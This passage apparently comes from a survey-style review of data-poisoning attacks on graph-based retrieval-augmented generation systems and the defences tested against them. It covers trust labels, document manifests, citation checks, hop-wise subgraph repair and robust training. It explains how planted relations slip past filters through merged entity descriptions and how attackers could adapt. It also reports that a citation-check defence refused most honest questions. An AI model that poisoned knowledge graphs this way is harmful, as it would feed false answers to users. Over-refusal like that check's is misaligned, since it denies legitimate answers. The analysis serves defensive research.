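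But the experimenters knew which texts were poisoned when they assigned the scores. A real operator has to score a source before knowing whether anyone has tampered with it, so poisoned text added to Wikipedia or the insurance trade paper would get that source's usual score. If an attacker placed the text for half his questions in sources that score 5, and the two measured rates applied to the two halves, the overall attack success rate would be about 67%.

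Honest sources, especially new ones, would also receive low scores. Liang and colleagues don't report how accuracy changes when a source rated 3 gives a true update and one rated 5 gives an outdated statement. Testing this would show whether the labels help the model recognise poison or just make it favour the higher-rated source.

Putting the score in the text is also unreliable. The extraction model must copy the score into the description of each entity and relation, and may drop it or attach it to the wrong claim. An attacker could write a high score into his own text. Liang and colleagues propose a fuller design in which the software attaches trust levels to entities, relations and summaries, the retriever uses them in ranking, and the model expresses uncertainty when equally trusted sources conflict. They haven't built it, because it would require re-engineering GraphRAG.

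### A list of approved documents

He tested a stricter source check as part of a defence with three layers. The first is a source filter, which re-ranks the retrieved chunks by

α × similarity + β × trust − γ × outlier

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. The trust term depends on a manifest, a list of approved documents with a hash for each. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any edit to the file changes it. A chunk from an approved, unaltered document has a trust value of 2, while one that the software can't trace to the manifest has a value of −1. The outlier term penalises near-duplicates, unusual length or style, and chunks that only one method of retrieval ranks highly.

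The second layer, a graph check, compares retrieved relations with a table of 145 official values and deletes any that contradict it. The third layer checks citations. A small model judges whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer, contradicts it, or does neither. If the evidence doesn't clearly support a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

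He ran every combination of layers against the attack adapted from GragPoison, on 72 poisoned and 78 clean questions, with three repeats of each. The table counts refusals as wrong answers.

| Layers in use | ASR | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
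| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Source filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph check and citation check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | about 26% |

(The last column counts a question as correct if at least two of the three answers were, except in the bottom row, which gives the share of individual answers.)

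Using all three layers together gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR), tied with the source filter plus the citation check. But the system with all three refused four out of five poisoned questions and answered fewer of them correctly than the system with no defence. The citation check alone lowered accuracy on clean questions by 74 points. Six of the seven defended versions met the success threshold the thesis had set in advance, an ASR of no more than 7.9%, but four of those six did so mainly by refusing to answer.

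Reporting accuracy only for the questions the system answered would also hide this. On that measure, the full defence scored 81.8% on poisoned questions, compared with 42.1% for the undefended system.

### Why the citation check refused so much

The check refused honest questions partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks and could rarely confirm it. In the main run, every refusal followed a verdict that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted the sentence, and the check never found a contradiction. A version that compared each sentence with the exact passage behind it would probably refuse far fewer honest questions.

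A citation check can find claims that the model made up, but it would still have trouble with poison, because a planted passage does support the false answer. With the source filter off, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that passed the check cited a planted passage. The checking model was also more confident about these answers than about correct ones, averaging 0.74 compared with 0.64.

The graph check failed for different reasons. Its table covered only about half the questions. The attack also contradicted where a rule applied rather than the number in it, so there was usually no wrong value to delete. Finally, the check left the original chunks unchanged, so the planted text still reached the model through them.

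The layers also need to be evaluated together. On its own, the source filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 points. With the citation check also running, the filter added only 14.8 points, because the check still withheld answers that the filter had made correct.

### The cost of the source filter

In a separate test on the clean index, the source filter didn't change accuracy. The lower confidence bound was a loss of 4.6 points, within the five-point margin the thesis allowed. Another version of the filter, which used a different graph search to identify outlier chunks, lowered accuracy by 32 points. Every document in the clean index was on the manifest, so the trust term was the same for every chunk and couldn't change their order. The loss must have come from the outlier check, which judged chunks by how the system had retrieved them.

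This test favoured the filter, just as Liang and colleagues' test favoured their labels. The manifest listed the genuine documents and none of the planted ones. That is realistic for building regulations, which have one official publisher, but a system that crawls the web can't list every genuine page in advance. The filter doesn't check content, so it would assign full trust to a false document on the list.

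The hash could give some protection against the edits that Wen and colleagues study, though this wasn't tested by He. The hash would no longer match if someone changed the insurer in the trade notice after the operator approved it, but if the change came before approval, the operator would be approving the false version.

### How filtered text still reached the model

The source filter removed every planted chunk from the model's context, but the attack still succeeded in five of 216 attempts. None of those five answers cited a planted chunk, and no answer from the clean index had ever been scored as a success. The full prompt was captured three times for each of two questions on which attacks got through in a later run. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared in the description of an entity or relation.

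LightRAG had already extracted entities and relations from every document in the index, including those that weren't on the manifest. The filter ran only on chunks, when a question arrived. In the bridge example, it would withhold the planted text about Vantry, but the description of Calder Works might already include the claim that Vantry insures the firm, and descriptions don't show which document each claim came from.

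The same gap let true information through. He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the index and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when the amendment was indexed and on the manifest, and 17 when it was indexed but not on the manifest. In the last case, the filter should have blocked the amendment and made the system fail. But the amendment's wording reached the model through descriptions, never through a chunk, for 14 of the 16 questions where it was distinctive enough to trace. The filter seemed harmless to unregistered updates only because it didn't fully block them.

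Removing the chunks cut the ASR from 15.7% to 2.3%, so the descriptions did much less damage than the chunks in this experiment. But the attacker hadn't written the poison to work through descriptions alone. Three other versions, each designed to evade one layer of the defence, did no better than the original attack. All three still depended on planted documents that the source filter could exclude as chunks, and none deliberately used the descriptions. A KEPo text, which ties its false claim to true facts about the same entity, might keep more of its effect in a description.

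Some defences built for flat RAG would have the same gap in a graph. RAGuard, as He describes it, removes each retrieved document in turn and flags any whose removal changes the answer. Removing the planted text about Vantry from the prompt wouldn't change the answer if the description of Calder Works still made the same claim.

The simplest remedy is to check documents before indexing and keep unapproved text out of the graph. This is enough if each document is either approved or rejected and the decision never changes. But an operator who wants to use less trusted sources cautiously, or who later learns that an approved source was compromised, needs to know what each document contributed to the graph.

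### What full provenance would require

Microsoft GraphRAG records the source chunks for each entity, but that doesn't solve the problem of merged descriptions. Suppose the description of Calder Works combines the local history, the trade notice and a planted text about Vantry, and its source list correctly includes all three. If the operator removes every entity with an untrusted source, the attacker can remove Calder Works from the graph just by mentioning it. If the operator keeps every entity with at least one trusted source, the claim about Vantry stays.

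The operator therefore needs a source for each claim. The operator could store the descriptions from each chunk separately and merge them only when a question arrives, after discarding the untrusted ones. For Jon, the character in the novel that Bertelsmann indexed, this would mean keeping 82 short descriptions and condensing them again for each question, or at least for each set of trusted sources. Alternatively, the model could cite a source for each clause when it writes the merged description. That would take less computation at question time, but the model could attach a false claim to the wrong source, so someone would have to check the citations.

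Provenance would also have to cover what the software calculates from the graph. Supporting relations from untrusted documents raise Vantry's degree, which can move its insurance relation up the ranking. They can also change which community Calder Works belongs to and what that community's summary contains. Deleting the false sentence from a description wouldn't undo these changes. The software would have to recalculate degrees and communities without the untrusted relations and regenerate every summary that used them.

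Even a system that shows the model only approved passages isn't completely safe. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) describes how an untrusted change to a graph can alter which trusted records the system retrieves. In HippoRAG 2, for example, a false triple could direct the search towards a genuine but irrelevant passage. Every passage in the prompt would have a good source, but the one that answers the question would be missing.

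### Whether voting between documents could give a guarantee

Some defences for flat RAG have a mathematical guarantee. According to He's summary, the method of Xiang and colleagues (2024) divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers. If five passages each form their own group and one is poisoned, the attacker controls one of the five answers and can't win a majority vote. Because He doesn't test this method, the case for or against using it on a graph has to rest on reasoning.

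The guarantee depends on each planted passage affecting only one group, and graph construction breaks that condition. In the building-regulations experiment, each planted passage yielded nine or ten relations on average. If a system retrieved 20 relations and treated each as a separate group, two planted passages could supply most of them. Merged descriptions make this worse, because one passage that mentions ten entities can alter ten descriptions. A guarantee would have to limit how many groups one document can affect, and a graph sets no useful limit on that.

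An operator could restore the condition by dividing the documents before building any graphs. With five parts and a separate graph for each, a planted document could affect only one graph and therefore one vote. But a multi-hop question needs all its facts in the same graph. If the local history and the trade notice are assigned to parts at random, they end up together only one time in five, and even then only one of the five graphs can answer the bridge question. The other four votes would be guesses or abstentions.

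It would help if the corpus repeated each fact. If five separate documents recorded each fact, an average of 2.3 of the five graphs would contain both facts. With ten documents per fact, the average would be 4.0, enough to keep a correct majority despite one planted document if all four answered correctly. But few specialised collections repeat their facts that often, and people build graphs mainly to link scarce facts.

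Voting on each step separately would avoid splitting the chain. The system would use each document to answer who built the bridge, settle on Calder Works by vote, and then do the same for who insures that firm. This requires correct sub-questions and a source for every relation, so the operator still faces the problem of provenance. It also requires more honest documents than planted ones at every step. In the bridge example, only the trade notice names Northmoor as the insurer, so one planted document naming Vantry would tie the vote.

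## Checking and repairing the retrieved subgraph

A program can check whether the relations retrieved for a question fit together, instead of voting between documents. A planted fact may break the chain that a multi-hop question needs, or add a second answer to one of its steps. The program can detect either problem without identifying which document is false. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues built HoG-GRAG (Hop-wise Guard for GraphRAG) to do this. It runs between retrieval and answering and leaves the graph itself unchanged.

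### Answering one step at a time

HoG-GRAG starts from an ordered list of sub-questions. For the bridge question, these are "Who built the Tarrow Bridge?" and "Which company insures that builder?" A small language model (GPT-5-mini) answers the first using only the retrieved evidence, listing every candidate the evidence supports, even if another sentence contradicts that candidate. The program puts the answer into the second sub-question and repeats the process. It flags the question if any step has no candidate (a hop failure) or more than one (a hop ambiguity).

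When a flag starts the repair, the program goes through the sub-questions again, accepting the first candidate at each step and setting the others aside. If the retrieved evidence yields no candidate, it searches the full graph. If that fails too, it switches to the most recent candidate it set aside and discards everything it accepted after that point. If no candidates remain set aside, it goes back one step and answers that step again from the full graph. Once every step has an answer, the answering model receives only the evidence for the accepted answers.

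Suppose an attacker plants a claim that Hexley Marine, an invented shipyard, built the bridge, and adds facts about the yard's owner and location. Local search retrieves the false construction relation and misses the true one.

| Stage | Sub-question | Where the program looks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Builder of the bridge | Retrieved evidence | Hexley Marine |
| Detection | Insurer of Hexley Marine | Retrieved evidence | No candidate, so it flags the question |
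| Repair | Builder of the bridge | Retrieved evidence | Accepts Hexley Marine |
| Repair | Insurer of Hexley Marine | Retrieved evidence, then full graph | No candidate, so it goes back a step |
| Repair | Builder of the bridge | Full graph | Accepts Hexley Marine, sets Calder Works aside |
| Repair | Insurer of Hexley Marine | Full graph | No candidate, so it switches to Calder Works |
| Repair | Insurer of Calder Works | Full graph | Northmoor Mutual |

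The answering model receives two relations, both true. The attack fails because the attacker never gave Hexley Marine an insurer.

### When the false chain is complete

Now suppose the attacker names Dunmere Foundry, a real firm in the corpus that Estover insures, as the builder. If local search again misses the true builder, detection finds one builder and one insurer and raises no flag, and the system answers "Estover". One of the published failures follows this pattern. The question was which stadium hosted the bowl game that Nevada won under coach Jeff Tisdel. The poison replaced the Las Vegas Bowl with the Rose Bowl. The retrieved evidence also contained a stadium for the Rose Bowl, and each step had exactly one answer.

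If local search retrieves both builders, HoG-GRAG flags the question, but the repair can make things worse. The program accepts whichever builder the model lists first. If that is Dunmere Foundry, the next step finds Estover and completes the chain. The program backtracks only after a failure, so it never tries Calder Works. The answering model then receives evidence for only the false chain, whereas without the defence it would have received evidence for both.

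If a false fact enters at the last step, no later step can contradict it. If GragPoison has added Vantry Assurance as a second insurer of Calder Works, HoG-GRAG picks the insurer whose evidence overlaps more with the evidence it accepted for the builder. Both insurance relations involve Calder Works, so the two insurers could easily tie. In another published failure, the candidates for the opening year of a cricket ground were 1857 and 1860. They tied, and the program wrongly picked 1860.

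### How many answers it recovered

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested HoG-GRAG on the same two systems and question sets as in the paraphrasing test, with GPT-4o-mini running both systems. As before, each combination of system and question set had 300 poisoned questions, which the system had answered correctly until the attack. They also used 300 clean questions that the system had answered correctly. The GragPoison-style text targeted at least one step of each poisoned question.

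| System and questions | Flagged, of 300 poisoned | Recovered, of those flagged | Recovered, of all 300 | False alarms, of 300 clean | Clean answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 248 (82.67%) | 180 (72.58%) | 60.0% | 23 (7.67%) | 5 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 239 (79.67%) | 202 (84.52%) | 67.3% | 19 (6.33%) | 3 |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 232 (77.33%) | 162 (69.83%) | 54.0% | 28 (9.33%) | 7 |
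| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 212 (70.67%) | 130 (61.32%) | 43.3% | 24 (8.00%) | 4 |

The recovery rates of 61.32 to 84.52% appear to be shares of the flagged questions, although the paper presents them as shares of all the poisoned ones. They correspond to whole numbers of questions only if the denominator is the number flagged (180 out of 248 is 72.58%, while 72.58% of 300 is 217.7). All 300 questions had wrong answers before the defence ran, so the ones it didn't flag stayed wrong. HoG-GRAG therefore restored between 43% and 67% of the answers, which is still far better than paraphrasing, which left at least 90% of the attacks successful.

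Repair took an average of 3.1 to 4.0 extra calls to GPT-5-mini per question. It also damaged some clean answers, and if all the losses came from false alarms, it spoiled 19 of the 94 it touched. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report no significant loss at the 1% level. However, every clean question was answered correctly at the start, so the defence could only lose correct answers. An exact test on the seven lost with LightRAG on MuSiQue gives p = 0.016.

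At these rates, repair restores more answers than it loses only if poisoning succeeds on more than about 1.5 to 4% of questions, depending on the system and question set. Attacks on a few questions in a busy service would fall below that threshold, although an answer chosen by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary mistake. False alarms would probably be more common in practice, because real users ask questions that the corpus can't answer, and those cause hop failures even without an attack.

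The share of poison removed overstates how well repair targets poison, because repair also removes most of the retrieved material. On MuSiQue with Microsoft GraphRAG, it cut about 63% of the material and 66% of the poison. On HotpotQA with LightRAG, it cut 76% of the material and 75% of the poison. Cutting the same amount at random would have removed about as much poison in those two cases, though it would also have discarded true evidence that the repair kept. In the other two cases, repair removed over 91% of the poison while cutting 76 to 81% of the material.

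Hop failures accounted for 71 to 84% of the flags, which is surprising for an attack that only adds relations. This is probably because the systems retrieved only five relations per question, and each false relation came with three supporting ones, which could push out the true relation. A system that retrieves more would keep both the true and the false relation more often, and would then have to rely on candidate order or the tie-break.

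### What the method takes for granted

In the experiments, the sub-questions came from existing datasets rather than from a model. MuSiQue includes its own, and those for HotpotQA came from BREAK, a dataset of questions already split into steps. A deployed system would need a model to write them, and it would sometimes make mistakes. In *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini made at least one error in a similar planning step for 8.0% of MuSiQue questions and 6.1% of HotpotQA questions.

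All the test questions had two steps. In a longer chain, a false entity has more later steps at which to fail, which should help detection, but clean questions also have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If false alarms occurred independently at each step, a rate of 7.67% for two steps would rise to about 15% for four.

The ambiguity signal also works only if each step has one right answer. Northmoor insures three firms, so a sub-question about its clients would look poisoned. If Calder Works really changed insurers, there would be two candidate insurers, and the tie-break ignores dates.

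No attacker in these tests adapted to the defence. GPT-5-mini wrote the false relation and its supporting facts for one sub-question at a time, without seeing the next sub-question. GragPoison's supporting facts can include the answer to the next sub-question, such as the county where a false head office is located. An attacker who did this for every question would avoid many of the hop failures that led to most of the detections.

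Repair also requires the true relation to exist somewhere in the graph. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues assume it does, following Liang and colleagues, whose attacker only adds text. If an attacker instead edits the trade notice to name Vantry rather than Northmoor, each step has exactly one candidate, so HoG-GRAG flags nothing, and the full graph has no true relation to use for the repair.

The edits by Wen and colleagues that break references would have a different effect. If the notice no longer makes clear which firm Northmoor insures, the second step has no candidate, and HoG-GRAG can flag the question. But it can't find the missing relation in the full graph either. As printed, the algorithm would alternate between these two steps forever, so a working version needs a stopping limit. The system could then refuse to answer, which is better than naming the wrong insurer.

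### Errors that nobody planted

Graphs also contain false and missing relations without an attack. Ma and colleagues checked relations that several language models had extracted from benchmark documents and found that the models made the same kinds of error in different proportions. These errors included triples that reverse the meaning of a negative sentence, like the one about Einstein's Nobel Prize. False relations cause retrieval drift, in which the search follows a plausible but wrong relation and continues from the wrong entity. Missing relations cause what Ma and colleagues call retrieval hallucination, in which the search continues from the best available candidate even though none is right.

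Their system, CS-RAG, also splits the question into steps, but it scores the candidates instead of counting them. It turns the scores for a step into shares p that add up to 1 and calculates the effective number of candidates:

N = 1 / Σp²

If Northmoor and Vantry each have a share of 0.5, N is 2. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, N is 1.2. When N is above a threshold (1.5 for MuSiQue and 2.0 for HotpotQA), CS-RAG searches the original passages for that step instead of building on those candidates.

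This made the system much less sensitive to a poor graph. On HotpotQA, HippoRAG 2 had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 66.2 when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite built the graph, but only 22.8 when the small Qwen-3-1.7B did. CS-RAG scored 70.6 and 66.4, respectively. Ma and colleagues also corrupted each triple near the question's entities with a probability of 10 to 50%. CS-RAG's score stayed almost constant, while the other tested systems' scores fell.

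Much of this robustness comes from using the graph less. With the graph from Qwen-3-1.7B, only 14 to 18% of steps passed the check. On HotpotQA with a graph built by GPT-4o-mini, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.2 cut the share of passing steps from 62% to 20%, and exact-match accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.7%.

The passages are a safe fallback in these tests because Ma and colleagues corrupted only the triples, not the documents. If extraction had wrongly produced the triple about Vantry, CS-RAG could still find Northmoor in the trade notice. But a document about Vantry planted by an attacker would be among the passages CS-RAG searched.

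The check can also pass a step whose leading candidate is wrong, because it measures only how clearly that candidate leads. If Vantry is the only insurer the search finds, N is 1 and the step passes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Even without an attacker, 5 to 18% of the steps that passed had no correct candidate, depending on the question set and the model that built the graph.

*Less is More* (2025) describes a simpler filter, in which a language model rates the reliability of each triple and the software drops those with low scores. The model might reject a triple in which Estover insures a river. But its only input is the two entities and the relation, so it has no basis for preferring Northmoor to Vantry when the contract is private.

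### Random noise and chosen targets

Random errors seldom affect the relations that a particular question needs. If 10% of relations are wrong at random, a two-hop question has a 19% chance of depending on at least one wrong relation. An attacker can add a false relation exactly where the question will use it and then plant other facts that support it, whereas random errors rarely support one another.

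In *GraphRAG-LTM*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested random and targeted deletion, with LLaMA3-8B writing the answers. Deleting 5% of the triples at random left the average F1 score unchanged at 30.8. Their strongest attack reworded the question to mislead the retriever and also deleted triples that linked entities from different documents. It reduced the score to 13.9, but rewording alone reduced it to 14.7, so the targeted deletions added little. Isolating the effect of targeting would require deleting the same linking triples while keeping the original question.

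Fei and colleagues train the answering model itself to tolerate a corrupted graph. Their system, DMI-RAG, trains the model to favor responses based on a clean graph over responses based on a corrupted one. It also trains the model to treat a harmlessly altered subgraph as similar to the original and a corrupted one as different. A second model produces increasingly confusing corruptions as training goes on.

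The method was tested with Qwen-7B on HotpotQA questions and a Wikidata graph corrupted with equal parts of added relations, deleted relations and changed relation types. The table shows how much of its exact-match accuracy each system lost, including ATM, an earlier method that trains models on adversarial text.

| Share of relations corrupted | DMI-RAG | ATM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2% | 12.3% |
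| 20% | 8.9% | 21.4% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

At 30%, DMI-RAG's accuracy fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, and ATM's from 43.1% to 30.2%. Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 GPUs, and answering became 38% slower.

The poster describes an attacker who picks changes to produce particular wrong answers, but it refers to the corruption in its main test as "noise" and doesn't report how often a chosen false answer appeared. A targeted attack can also require much less corruption. In the LightRAG graph that He attacked, 30% would be more than 6,800 relations, while GragPoison could change the bridge answer with one false relation and three supporting ones. Fei and colleagues say that DMI-RAG also withstood three attackers with full knowledge of the defence, but they don't report attack success rates for those tests.

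DMI-RAG's training includes deleted relations, which HoG-GRAG assumes do not occur. A model may be able to use what it learned in training to replace a missing fact that came from Wikidata, but not one that came from a private insurance contract.

### Looking for unusual structure

An operator could also search the whole graph for false relations before anyone asks a question. Wang and colleagues tested four ways to find the false triples that AURA, their protection against theft, had added to the MetaQA film graph.

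| Method | What it examines | False triples found |
|---|---|---|
| ODDBALL | Degree and similar statistics | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec check | Whether a triple fits its surroundings | 3.3% |
| SEKA | Structure and meaning together | 5.5% |
| TransE, trained on the clean graph | How plausible each triple is | 19.8% |

Removing the triples TransE flagged lowered AURA's failure rate only from 94.7% to 82.3%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many true triples each method flagged, so the lowest detection rates may be no better than chance. A method that flagged 5% of all triples at random would also find about 5% of the false ones. The graph was also unusual in that almost two-thirds of its triples were false, so methods that look for rare exceptions might do better against a few planted relations.

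Detection also depends on the type of false triple. The structural method found about 21% of the false triples when AURA used only invented entities, and the Node2Vec check found about 29% when AURA used only false relations between existing entities.

Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to train TransE on clean data, because a thief would have only the altered graph. An operator, however, may have a copy from before the attack. But a model trained on that copy could also score true new facts, such as a real change of insurer, as implausible.

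Degree would not help much in the bridge example. With three supporting relations, Vantry has degree 4, while Northmoor, a real insurer with three clients, has degree 3. A detector that flagged small, newly connected firms would probably flag both, along with most obscure companies in the corpus.
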